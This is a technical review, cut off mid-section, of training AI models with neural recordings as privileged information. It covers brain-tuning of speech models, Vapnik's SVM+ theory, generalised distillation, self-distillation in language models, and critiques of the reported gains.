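# Neural recordings as training-only information for AI: privileged information and brain-tuning

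## Neural recordings, encoding models and the claim to be tested

A neural recording is a measurement of brain activity paired with the stimulus that evoked it, such as a spoken sentence and the change in blood oxygen that followed in a listener's temporal lobe. Neuroscientists collect these recordings to study the brain, but some machine-learning researchers also use them to train AI models, reasoning that the brain of someone who can do a task holds information about how to do it. The model uses the recordings only during training and afterwards works from the stimulus alone. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, called this kind of data "privileged information", meaning information that a learner has about its training examples but will not have later.

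Volunteers lay in an MRI scanner and listened to stories from *The Moth*, a storytelling podcast, while the scanner took an image of the brain every two seconds. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fed the same stories to a speech language model, a neural network already trained on many hours of recorded speech, and adjusted it to predict the images better. They call this procedure brain-tuning, and the hope is that the model learns something from the listeners' brain activity. They then tested the model on ordinary audio tasks, such as transcribing speech or detecting which phonemes occur in a clip, using audio with no accompanying scans.

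### Training, testing and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with a target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The formula for the error is the training objective. The target is often a label, which is an answer that a person has attached to the example, such as a transcript of a sound clip. The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, called its internal features. A network trained for one purpose can often serve another because the same features are useful for both.

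A network with enough parameters can also fit accidental patterns in its training examples, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore hold back some data to test generalisation, which is success on examples outside the training set. Moussa and colleagues trained on 24 of their 27 stories, used two to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last. Some tests of generalisation are harder than others. A model may do well on a new story from the same podcast, which closely resembles the training stories, but fail on a phone call from a noisy street.

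Regularisation is any addition to training that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. It complicates the interpretation of nearly every experiment in this field, because training a network to predict brain activity as well as labels may act as regularisation even if the brain activity contains nothing useful.

Modern models usually learn in two stages. The first and longer stage, pretraining, uses a large, general body of data. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, two of the speech language models that Moussa and colleagues used, had each learned from about 960 hours of audio by filling in masked stretches of sound. The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the pretrained model to something more specific. Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned their models with brain scans that covered 6.4 hours of listening per volunteer, less than 0.7% of the length of the pretraining audio. Researchers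 then test the model on downstream tasks, which differ from the one it trained on.

### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal with electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond, and no instrument can record all of these pulses in a living human brain. Every method gives up spatial detail, temporal detail, or coverage.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain but measures neural activity only indirectly, through the oxygen in the blood that flows to active tissue. It divides the brain into small volumes called voxels. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes scans of eight people listening to stories, with cubic voxels 2.6 millimetres on a side. That volume of cortex holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Stronger magnets give somewhat better resolution. The Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection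 of responses to photographs described in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, has 1.8-millimetre voxels and an image every 1.6 seconds.

fMRI is less precise in time than in space. The blood response lags the neurons by several seconds and spreads out over several more, and a storyteller says about six words between one image and the next. Sources of noise include head movement, slow drift in the signal and nearby blood vessels. To reduce head movement, LeBel and colleagues had a foam case milled to the shape of each volunteer's head.

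Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce outside the head. Both track brain activity from one millisecond to the next, but locating its source is much harder. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* gives a spatial resolution of centimetres for EEG and millimetres for MEG. *Pre-Operative Functional Mapping in Patients with Brain Tumors by fMRI and MEG* notes that MEG's spatial resolution is worse for sources deep in the brain.

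EEG also picks up blinks and muscle activity, which take work to deal with. In *A multivariate comparison of electroencephalogram and functional magnetic resonance imaging to electrocorticogram*, Ebrahiminia, Cichy and Khaligh-Razavi (2022) showed 21 volunteers 125 pictures, 32 times each. They filtered out everything above 40 hertz, where muscle activity overlaps heavily with the brain's, picked out the blink and movement components by eye, and averaged trials in batches of five or six before trying to tell object categories apart.

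Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from a grid on the surface of the brain, with a spatial resolution finer than a centimetre, according to *Functional imaging of the exposed brain*. Fine electrodes inserted into the tissue can pick up single neurons. In people, both methods require surgery, so the recordings come mostly from patients, and surgeons place the electrodes according to medical need. The ECoG data that Ebrahiminia and colleagues used for comparison came from 912 electrodes in 11 people with epilepsy, and only 111 of those electrodes responded selectively to the pictures.

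Two-photon imaging is a form of laser microscopy used on animals, mostly mice. Researchers give the animal's neurons a protein that fluoresces when calcium flows into an active cell, and film the glow through a window in the skull. They can record thousands of individual neurons at once, though usually within a patch of cortex about a millimetre across. The glow outlasts the electrical pulse by a substantial fraction of a second, which blurs the timing. Several of the vision experiments use animal recordings. Recordings from a mouse's visual cortex can provide cell-by-cell detail about vision, but they can't be used to study how the brain understands sentences.

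### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a neural recording from a stimulus, or from the internal features of an AI model given that stimulus. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, set out the standard recipe for fMRI. The researcher first turns the stimulus into a list of numbers $x(t)$ for each moment $t$. Then, separately for each voxel $v$, the regression finds weights $w$ that give the best prediction

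$$\hat r_v(t) = \sum_d w_{v,d}\cdot x(t-d),$$

where the delays $d$, for instance 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, allow for the slow blood response. A penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression, limits overfitting. The last step compares predicted and measured responses on data that the regression has not seen.

A model's brain alignment is how well its features predict recordings in this way. In an ordinary encoding model, the features stay fixed and only the weights $w$ are fitted, so the procedure measures alignment without changing the network. Brain-tuning uses much the same prediction error to train the network that produces the features.

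A correlation of 0.5 between prediction and recording could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy the recording is. Researchers therefore compare it with the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do. They calculate the ceiling by presenting the same stimulus repeatedly and measuring how much of the response recurs. LeBel and colleagues played one ten-minute story in all five of their listening sessions for this purpose.

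In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab, Pitkow and colleagues (2026) simulate simplified fMRI data in which the stimulus drives 40% of the variance in a single response, measurement noise 40%, and variability in the brain itself 20%. They consider this broadly in line with recent visual fMRI datasets, where the stimulus-driven share ranges from roughly 20% to 60%. A perfect model would then explain 40% of the variance, a correlation of $\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$. Averaging five repetitions divides the variance from both noise sources by five, provided the noise is independent each time, and raises the ceiling to $0.4/(0.4+0.6/5)\approx 77\%$ of the variance. Ceilings also differ between voxels. Moussa and colleagues kept only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per listener.

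If a listener's attention wanders, or a line brings back a private memory, the response will differ between hearings and count as noise, even though it reflects real thinking. A network that receives only the audio cannot learn this variation, because the best it can do is predict the average response to that audio. This kind of training can therefore capture only the thinking that the stimulus reliably evokes, which limits the claim that recordings expose "how humans think".

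### What the idea is not

A brain-computer interface also runs a trained model on neural recordings, but it needs new recordings whenever it is used. For example, a device that turns a paralysed patient's cortical activity into text stops working if the electrodes are removed.

Brain-inspired architectures build a principle of the brain's design, such as a wiring pattern or a learning rule, into the network, and they need no recordings during training. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) explicitly distinguish building cognitive abilities into the architecture from their own proposal, which is to use data about cognition to supervise networks that otherwise learn as current ones do.

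A larger literature uses encoding models to compare finished models with brains, without changing the models. These comparisons can mislead. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that predicted activity in the auditory cortex even though they had learned only from written text. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters will appear to track speech. When Toneva's group disrupted the models' information about word length, the prediction failed.

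### The claim in four steps

The case for training on neural recordings is a chain, and each link can fail while the others hold:

1. The recordings hold information relevant to the task.
2. Labels and text do not already supply that information.
3. A training objective can transfer it into the model.
4. The gain justifies the cost of recording.

Encoding models give only indirect evidence that a recording contains information useful for a task. An accurate prediction shows that the recording varies with some property of the stimulus, but that property may not help with the task. For example, it might be the loudness of a voice when the task is to work out what the speaker means. Decoding is better evidence. If a simple classifier can predict the answer to the task from the recording, as Ebrahiminia and colleagues found for object categories, then the recording contains at least part of the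 answer.

It is harder to establish whether the recordings provide new information. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that behaviour does not always reflect the process behind it, so a system can imitate people by using shortcuts and then fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. It seems right in principle that a recording might constrain the process itself. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* also reports that the large human imaging datasets lean heavily towards vision and language, which AI has largely mastered, so the existing recordings come mainly from the areas where ordinary training data is most plentiful. The relevant test is to train a comparison model on a rich substitute for the recordings. Moussa and colleagues did this by fine-tuning copies of their networks on the internal features of a larger speech model instead of the scans. If the copies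 had done equally well, the larger model could have replaced the scans.

The key experiment for transfer is the permuted control, which repeats the same training run with the recordings shuffled so that they no longer match the stimuli. Shuffled recordings have the same general statistics as the real ones, so a gain that survives the shuffling must come from regularisation or some other generic effect. Lewis and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the published improvements, and in their mathematical model even recordings entirely unrelated to the task help a little. Transfer also has to be tested on a downstream task, because a brain-tuned model that predicts brain recordings better has only learned what it was trained to do.

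A laboratory that can afford scanner time could instead spend the money on more labelled examples, so Lewis and colleagues measure the value of recordings by the number of extra labelled examples that would bring the same improvement. Mineault and colleagues made a cruder comparison in 2024, in bits per second. Speech carries about 39, and one estimate they cite puts the upper limit for a wide range of overt behaviour at about 10. Among the decoders they surveyed, the best fMRI system extracted about 7 and the best system using electrodes in the cortex about 13. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from very different tasks and reflect the decoder as much as the brain. But fMRI also needs a dedicated room, technicians and refrigerant for the magnet, while behaviour is easy to collect through crowdsourcing websites. On price alone, fMRI looks like a poor choice, and Mineault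 and colleagues see it mainly as a way to prove the concept. Bits per dollar stop mattering only when behaviour cannot reveal the information at all.

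## Learning using privileged information

The mathematical theory for using recordings only during training is fifteen years older than brain-tuning. Vapnik and Vashist (2009) named it learning using privileged information (LUPI) in *A new learning paradigm*.

An ordinary classifier learns from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ describes an example and $y_i$ is its label, here $+1$ or $-1$. In LUPI the training set consists of triples

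$$(x_1,x_1^*,y_1),\ \dots,\ (x_n,x_n^*,y_n),$$

all from the same unknown probability distribution. The extra item $x_i^*$ is the privileged information. The learner must find a function $f(x)$ that misclassifies new examples as rarely as possible, and $f$ takes $x$ alone.

Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, illustrate this with biopsies. A hospital wants a program that sorts images of tissue into cancerous and healthy. Its archive holds old images, the diagnosis for each, and the report that a pathologist wrote about it, perhaps mentioning aggressive growth of one type of cell among another. During an operation there is no time to wait for a report, so the program has to work from the pixels. The images are $x$, the reports $x^*$ and the diagnoses $y$. For a speech model, $x$ could be a sound clip, $x^*$ a listener's brain scan and $y$ a transcript. (Brain-tuning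 splits this up: the model first trains on clips and scans without labels, and the labels come in later, with the downstream task.)

Vapnik's motive was the observation that people need far fewer examples than machines do to learn. He put this down to teachers, who give students explanations, comparisons and metaphors as well as right answers. In the theory, however, the "teacher" can be any source of $x^*$. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2013) lists three kinds of privileged information that Vapnik proposed. The first is a technical model, such as a protein's known three-dimensional structure when the task is to classify the protein from its amino-acid sequence. The second is later events, such as a patient's symptoms after three months when the task is to predict the outcome after a year. The third is a holistic description, such as the pathologist's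 report. In one of Vapnik's experiments, a poet's holistic descriptions of handwritten digits helped a classifier of blurry digits more than sharper images of the same digits did.

Privileged information can reduce the number of examples a learner needs to get close to the best possible classifier $f(x)$, but it cannot improve that classifier. If a biopsy image lacks the detail that separates two diagnoses, training with reports will not add it.

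### From slack to SVM+

The first LUPI algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary $w\cdot x+b=0$. It looks for a boundary with a wide empty margin on both sides. The margin's width is $2/\|w\|$, so a small $\|w\|$ means a wide margin. Real data seldom leave the margin empty, and the "soft-margin" version therefore gives each training example an allowance $\xi_i$, its slack:

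$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

An example with zero slack lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and outside the margin. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and one with slack above 1 is misclassified. The constant $C$ sets how much weight training gives to reducing slack relative to widening the margin.

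If $x$ has $d$ components, the classifier has $d+1$ unknowns, but training must also find a slack for each of the $n$ examples, so collecting more data adds more unknowns. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that this is why soft-margin learning is slow, and they test the guess with a thought experiment. Suppose an oracle told the learner the slack that each training example has under the best classifier available. The learner would then only have to find the smallest $\|w\|$ that satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i$ with every $\xi_i$ known. This would leave only $d+1$ unknowns and make learning much faster.

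No pathologist can write "slack 1.7" on a slide. But a report that calls the tissue damaged, or the cells borderline, says something about which images even a good classifier will struggle with. SVM+ uses the privileged information as a stand-in for the oracle by making slack a function of $x^*$:

$$\xi_i = w^*\cdot x_i^*+b^*.$$

This is the correcting function. With it in place of the free slacks, as Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) show in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, the training problem becomes

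$$\min_{w,b,w^*,b^*}\ \tfrac12\left(\|w\|^2+\gamma\|w^*\|^2\right)+C\sum_{i=1}^n\left(w^*\cdot x_i^*+b^*\right)$$

subject, for every training example, to

$$y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-(w^*\cdot x_i^*+b^*)\quad\text{and}\quad w^*\cdot x_i^*+b^*\ge 0.$$

The first term still favors a wide margin. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the correcting function simple so that it can't fit each example separately. The third penalizes the total slack. The first constraint lets the classifier miss the margin on an example by at most the slack that the correcting function computes from $x^*$. The last constraint keeps slack from going negative. After training, the user keeps $w$ and $b$ and discards $w^*$ and $b^*$.

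### Why learning can speed up

Vapnik's learning theory measures the flexibility of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions, $h=d+1$. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on the $n$ training examples, then with high probability its error on new data is at most of the order $h/n$. If every classifier in the class makes mistakes, the bound weakens to the training error plus a term of order $\sqrt{h/n}$.

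If $h=100$ and the target excess error is 0.01, the error rate may be at most one percentage point above the best in the class. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the slow rate requires $\sqrt{100/n}=0.01$, or 1,000,000 examples, while the fast rate requires $100/n=0.01$, or 10,000. The saving grows with the precision required. For an excess error of 0.1, the slow rate would require 10,000 examples and the fast rate 1,000.

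An example explains the gap. Suppose two classifiers are wrong on 25% and 26% of cases. Their measured error rates vary by chance, so telling them apart takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ examples. Now suppose one classifier is never wrong and the other is wrong on 1% of cases. A few hundred examples will almost certainly include a mistake by the second, and one mistake is enough to rule it out. The oracle turns the first kind of problem into the second because the best classifier then satisfies every constraint, so a single violation eliminates a competing classifier. Vapnik and Vashist proved that a learner with the oracle's slacks reaches the $h/n$ rate.

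In practice, the learner has to estimate the correcting function from the same examples. Let $h^*$ be the VC dimension of the class of correcting functions. Vapnik and Vashist's second result bounds the classifier's error by the probability that the learned correcting function permits a mistake, plus a term of order $(h+h^*)/n$. The second term shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, but Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that the first normally converges at the slower rate $\sqrt{h^*/n}$, and faster only when the privileged information is specially suitable.

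Even the slow version can help if the correcting function is simple. Adding the two terms for $h=100$, again without constants, gives a requirement of about 59,000 examples for an excess error of 0.01 when the correcting function has $h^*=4$, compared with the original million. When $h^*=100$, the requirement is about 1,040,000, slightly more than without the privileged information.

This is awkward for brain scans. Moussa and colleagues kept at least 30,000 voxels per listener, and an unrestricted linear function of 30,000 numbers has a VC dimension of 30,001. The $\gamma$ term, or compressing the scan beforehand, has to reduce that dimension. Vapnik and Izmailov argue that choosing a suitable form of explanation is what separates good teachers from poor ones. With brain recordings, the researcher has to make that choice by selecting the brain regions and features, because a listener's cortical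 activity isn't tailored to a classifier.

### What has a proof

Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), went further with a relative of SVM+ that they call Privileged ERM. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data.) It chooses a classifier $f$ and a correcting function $\varphi$ together, to minimise

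$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left\{\tfrac1C\,\ell^*(\varphi(x_i^*),y_i)+\left[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell^*(\varphi(x_i^*),y_i)\right]_+\right\}.$$

Here $\ell$ and $\ell^*$ are the losses of the two functions, and $[t]_+$ is $t$ when positive and zero otherwise. The first term penalizes the correcting function's loss. The second penalizes the amount by which the classifier's loss exceeds the correcting function's loss.

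Their theorem shows that the excess error can fall as $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, even on a problem where ordinary ERM achieves only $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from a technical assumption, the theorem requires two conditions. First, some correcting function in the class must reproduce the best classifier's loss on every example, so $x^*$ has to reveal exactly where the best classifier fails. Second, the joint problem must be easy, meaning that no pair of functions that behaves very differently from the best pair performs almost as well. If the first condition fails, learning is still fast, but it may converge to a worse classifier.

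The paper constructs a case where all this holds. There are four possible inputs on a line, and the classifier is a threshold. The best threshold is wrong with probability $1/4-2\varepsilon$, and a very different threshold is only $3\varepsilon$ worse. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, ordinary ERM learns at the slow rate until it has about 55,000 examples. Pechyony and Vapnik then design privileged information that makes accounting for the second threshold's errors incur a large penalty, and Privileged ERM learns at the fast rate from the twelfth example. This proves that the speed-up is possible, but they designed the privileged information knowing which wrong threshold the learner might choose. The paper leaves open whether SVM+ itself has such a guarantee.

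Part of Pechyony and Vapnik's proof is wrong. It claims that the VC dimension of the combined problem equals the sum of the two classes' dimensions, $h+h^*$. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample in which each class has dimension $d$ and the combination has $3d$ rather than $2d$. The general picture still holds, because the paper shows that the combined dimension is at most about $13.8\,(h+h^*+1)$. Its more damaging result is that, when the loss counts errors, the worst-case guarantee for Privileged ERM can beat the one for ordinary ERM only if $h^*$ is at most about $2.25h$. The approach therefore guarantees no advantage from rich, high-dimensional privileged information.

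Sharoni and Sabato add that the limit applies to worst cases and to exact minimisation of the number of errors. Practical algorithms minimise a smoother substitute, which outliers can distort badly, and privileged information that identifies the outliers might help there for reasons the bound doesn't cover. The numbers also don't carry over to large neural networks, because with tens of millions of parameters $h$ is so large that guarantees of this kind are too loose to be informative, with or without a recording. The theory helps explain what makes privileged information useful, but it can't predict how large the effect will be in a speech model.

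### One weight per example

*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2013) compares SVM+ with the weighted SVM, a much older method that replaces the single slack penalty $C$ with a separate penalty $c_i$ for each example. It proves that for any SVM+ solution, some set of weights makes the weighted SVM find the same boundary. So however rich the pathologist's report $x^*$ is, it affects the classifier only through one number per image, which sets how much that image counts in training.

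Not every weighted SVM solution can be obtained with SVM+. When an SVM+ solution is expressed as a weighted SVM, its weighted average loss is always at least as large as its plain average loss, so the weights favour hard examples. Lapin and colleagues give a counterexample with three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. With weights of 4, 6 and 2, the weighted SVM finds the classifier $f(x)=-2x+3$, which classifies the first two points correctly and misclassifies the third, with slack 4. The weighted average loss is $2\times4/12\approx0.67$, which is below the plain average of $4/3\approx1.33$, so no privileged information can make SVM+ return this classifier.

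Lapin and colleagues proved a theorem about the solution SVM+ produces, so their result should take precedence over the nearly opposite description that Sharmanska and colleagues gave a year later. Sharmanska and colleagues describe SVM+ as concentrating on easy examples and playing down hard ones. This is a natural reading of the slack formula, because a large allowance looks like permission to ignore an example. If a recording showed that a training example was hopeless, for instance because the audio was garbled, SVM+ might be unable to act on that.

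Privileged information can still be useful. Lapin and colleagues say that neither method is better in general, because the weights must be obtained somehow and SVM+ has a principled way to compute them when $x^*$ exists. But their theorem does undermine the idea that SVM+ passes a teacher's concepts to the student. It also suggests the shortcut of using privileged information to weight the examples directly, as some researchers have done with brain recordings.

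### Generalised distillation

A second family of methods sends more through. Distillation began as a way to compress models, by training a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, adapted it so that the teacher's advantage is better data instead of greater size. Vapnik was one of the four authors. The method, generalised distillation, has three steps:

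1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict the labels $y_i$ from the privileged information $x_i^*$.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels $s_i=\sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$ for the training examples.
3. Train a student $f_s$ to predict both the true labels and the soft labels from $x_i$.

The function $\sigma$, known as softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly they spread. If the teacher gives three diagnoses scores of 4, 2 and 0, then $T=1$ yields probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while $T=4$ yields 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The true label would say only that the first diagnosis is correct. The soft label adds that the second was a serious candidate and the third less so. The student then minimises

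$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f_s(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how far the student trusts the teacher over the labels. At $\lambda=0$ it ignores the teacher altogether.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that a teacher helps when it belongs to a simple class, when it can approximate the truth better than the student can, and when the student learns faster from soft labels than from hard ones. They assume the last condition rather than derive it, and find it plausible because a soft label contains more information. Their four simulations are more instructive, because the teacher doesn't help the student in two of them. In each simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 200 examples with 50 features and tested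 them on 10,000 examples. The teacher accuracies below were measured with the privileged information $x^*$ available at test time.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student without help | Student with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's true distance from the boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| A noise-free copy of each input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The 3 features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
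| The 3 features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the second row, the teacher is far better than the student but can teach it almost nothing. The teacher does well because its inputs are clean. The student's inputs contain random noise, and the clean copies provide no information about how to remove it. The two-point gain is within the margin of error. In the fourth row, the privileged information is relevant to the rule the student needs, but that rule isn't linear in $x$ and the student can only learn linear rules.

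Both failures could happen with neural recordings. A recording may predict the label very well and still not help, if the prediction relies on information that the stimulus doesn't reveal or that the network can't represent. So a good decoder shows that the recording contains information about the label, but not that a model could learn anything from it.

In distillation, a trained teacher can also label any example for which $x^*$ exists, including unlabelled ones. In an experiment on small colour photographs, the teacher received clean images and the student received noisy versions of them. Distillation with only 300 labelled photographs brought no improvement, but the student improved significantly when the teacher also supplied soft labels for the rest of the 50,000 training images. A laboratory with many hours of brain scans but few labels is in a similar position.

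### Privileged information in language models

The idea is now common in training large language models, where the privileged information is usually text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical scheme, self-distillation. One copy of a model, the student, attempts a problem. A second copy, the teacher, receives extra material such as a worked solution and scores the attempt word by word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) proposes a version in which the teacher and student share their parameters, and only the teacher's input contains the extra material. These methods don't need a stronger model as the teacher, because the same model judges an attempt better when it has the solution in its input.

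How well the student learns depends a good deal on what the teacher is shown. *DOPD* (2026) compares several options for language tasks. High-level hints that outlined the steps without carrying them out brought the largest gains, 8.3 and 10.4 points in two comparisons. Giving the teacher the final answer led to worse student performance than giving it no privileged information, because the student overfitted to the answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a full chain of reasoning to the solution did not necessarily improve training. The paper also includes a condition in which the teacher sees an unrelated problem with its solution, which serves much the same purpose as shuffled recordings in a brain experiment.

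*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which privileged information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. A teacher that already has the solution does not need to hesitate or try another route, so the student learns to skip exploration that it still needs. The review borrows a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe when the student could work it out from what it will perceive later, and harmful when the student would have to presuppose or memorise it. The noise-free inputs in the second row of the table break this rule. *PG-SFT* (2026) lists other recently reported problems, including biased solutions, suppressed self-correction and unstable gains.

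### Do the reported gains come from the privileged information?

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran several of the experiments that had supported the framework and found explanations for the results other than privileged information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a student network on small, coarse images of handwritten digits and its teacher on the full-size originals. The student beat a network trained without a teacher, but both had stopped after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues let the training continue, the difference disappeared. The teacher had also been trained for 50 passes, so the method hadn't saved computation.

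Another experiment tested TRAM, which first trains a network's shared layers together with an output branch that receives $x^*$, and then trains a second branch without $x^*$ for later use. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it learned exactly as fast when Provodin and colleagues replaced the privileged information with zeros, which means that the benefit came from the two-branch design. In a third case, predicting the forces in a robot arm, the student did better the closer the teacher's outputs were to zero. A teacher that always outputs zero provides no information about the arm, though it may help by regularising the student.

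Vacek (2018), in *Ordering as privileged information*, tried to repeat a test from the 2009 paper that was part of the original evidence for SVM+. The task was to predict whether an artificial time series would rise or fall, and the privileged information was the values around the target moment. He couldn't reproduce the published results for SVM+ or for the plain SVM, and suspects that he generated the series with different settings.

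Provodin and colleagues repeated the simulation in the first row of the table with more data. The unaided student's accuracy rose from 87% with 200 examples to 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, while the distilled student stayed at 95% throughout. They present this as a limitation, which it is, but the theory also predicts it. Privileged information helps a student reach its accuracy limit with fewer examples but doesn't raise that limit, so any gain must vanish with enough labels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already made this point about their digit experiment. A stronger objection is that the privileged information in Provodin's simulation was nearly perfect. It gave each example's exact distance from the boundary, and few real sources come close to that.

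The theoretical objection is stronger. In plain linear regression with more examples than features, the teacher predicts $y$ from $x$ and $x^*$ together, and the student then fits the teacher's predictions from $x$ on the same examples. Provodin and colleagues calculate that this makes the student's estimates slightly worse. In fact the student learns exactly the weights it would have learned from the labels, because the teacher's errors on the training data are uncorrelated with $x$. Any gain must come from something else, such as unlabelled examples, or a teacher that uses only a few relevant features and is therefore unlikely to overfit. The second explains why distillation worked so well in the third row of the table.

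The last part of the critique uses four real datasets, on online shopping, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. In the shopping data, the task was to predict purchases, and the privileged information was whether the customer had clicked on the item or put it in the basket. This information clearly helped the teacher, which scored 73.2 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect prediction is 100, compared with 63.1 for an ordinary network. The distilled student and TRAM both scored 62.9. Across all four datasets, the teacher was between 1 and 10 points better than the ordinary network, but the distilled student was never more than 0.04 points better.

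These results should lower expectations, but they don't settle whether brain recordings can help. Three of the datasets hold between 90,000 and 900,000 records, so labels were plentiful and privileged information had little room to speed up learning. Clicks also resemble the noise-free inputs in the failed simulation, since they partly reflect a decision that the customer's profile doesn't determine. Provodin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out transfer in general. They show that researchers can easily mistake the effects of longer training, a different architecture or regularisation for transfer. A study of neural recordings has to exclude all three and test tasks where labels are scarce. How scarce depends on the noise in the recording and its relevance to the task, and Lewis and colleagues work this out for a simple linear model of brain data.

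## How a neural recording enters a training objective

In most experiments with neural recordings, researchers have weighted training examples by the brain's response, trained networks to predict the recording or to match the brain's pattern of similarities between stimuli, or trained one network layer to reproduce features extracted from the recording. These experiments do not use SVM+ or generalised distillation. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is a stimulus, $y_i$ its label, $r_i$ the recording it evoked (the $x_i^*$ of LUPI), and $h(x_i)$ the model's internal features.

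### Weighting the training examples

The simplest method changes how much each example counts:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i (1+c_i)\,\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big),$$

where $c_i\ge 0$ is a single number computed from the recording. This assumes that the recording reveals which examples deserve more weight, and that one number per example is enough to express it.

In *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018) tried this with fMRI from one man who had viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They set four yes-or-no tasks, one each for detecting humans, animals, buildings and food in a photograph. They used 1,427 voxels from seven regions of higher visual cortex, which respond to things such as faces, bodies and places, and left out the early visual areas, which respond more to edges and colours.

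They first trained an SVM to recognise the category from the voxels alone and converted its score for each image into a probability between 0 and 1, which became $c_i$. To avoid scoring images that the SVM had trained on, they split the images into five parts and scored each part with an SVM trained on the other four. Only the 646 images with a single clear category could receive a weight. A photograph of a person with a dog got $c_i=0$ and counted as usual. Then they trained a second SVM on features of the image, with the loss

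$$(1+c_i)\,\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

If $y_i f(x_i)=0.2$, the image is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and the ordinary loss is 0.8. A weight of 0.9 raises it to 1.52.

The weights improved accuracy in all four categories (p < 0.01 in each), whether the image features were a hand-designed summary of edge directions or the outputs of AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. The gain was larger with the hand-designed features, and Fong and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's features may already contain some of the information in the weights. If so, the weights would probably help today's much stronger vision models even less.

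The regions that helped were mostly the ones a neuroscientist would expect. Fong and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 127 combinations of the seven regions. When the task was to recognise humans from the hand-designed features, 63 of the 64 combinations that included the extrastriate body area, which responds to body parts, did better than average. The parahippocampal place area, which responds to places, helped with buildings and, more surprisingly, with food.

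Their permutation test, however, shuffled the region names, not the recordings, so it shows that some regions helped more than others but doesn't replace a control with shuffled recordings. Since $c_i$ is the estimated probability that an image belongs to the category, the weights mainly increase the penalty for missing a clear positive example. A constant extra weight on every positive example would have a similar effect and wouldn't require brain scans. Shuffling the weights among images of the same category would have tested this.

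It is also unclear what a large weight means. In the preprint, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017) assumed that a strong response means the image is easy to recognise. They dropped this assumption in the published version because testing it would require data on how well people recognise each image. They tentatively favoured a more modest explanation, that a heavily weighted image evokes a typical response for its category. Such images tended to show one dominant object.

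### Predicting the recording

A second method gives the network an extra output layer, or head, that predicts the recording:

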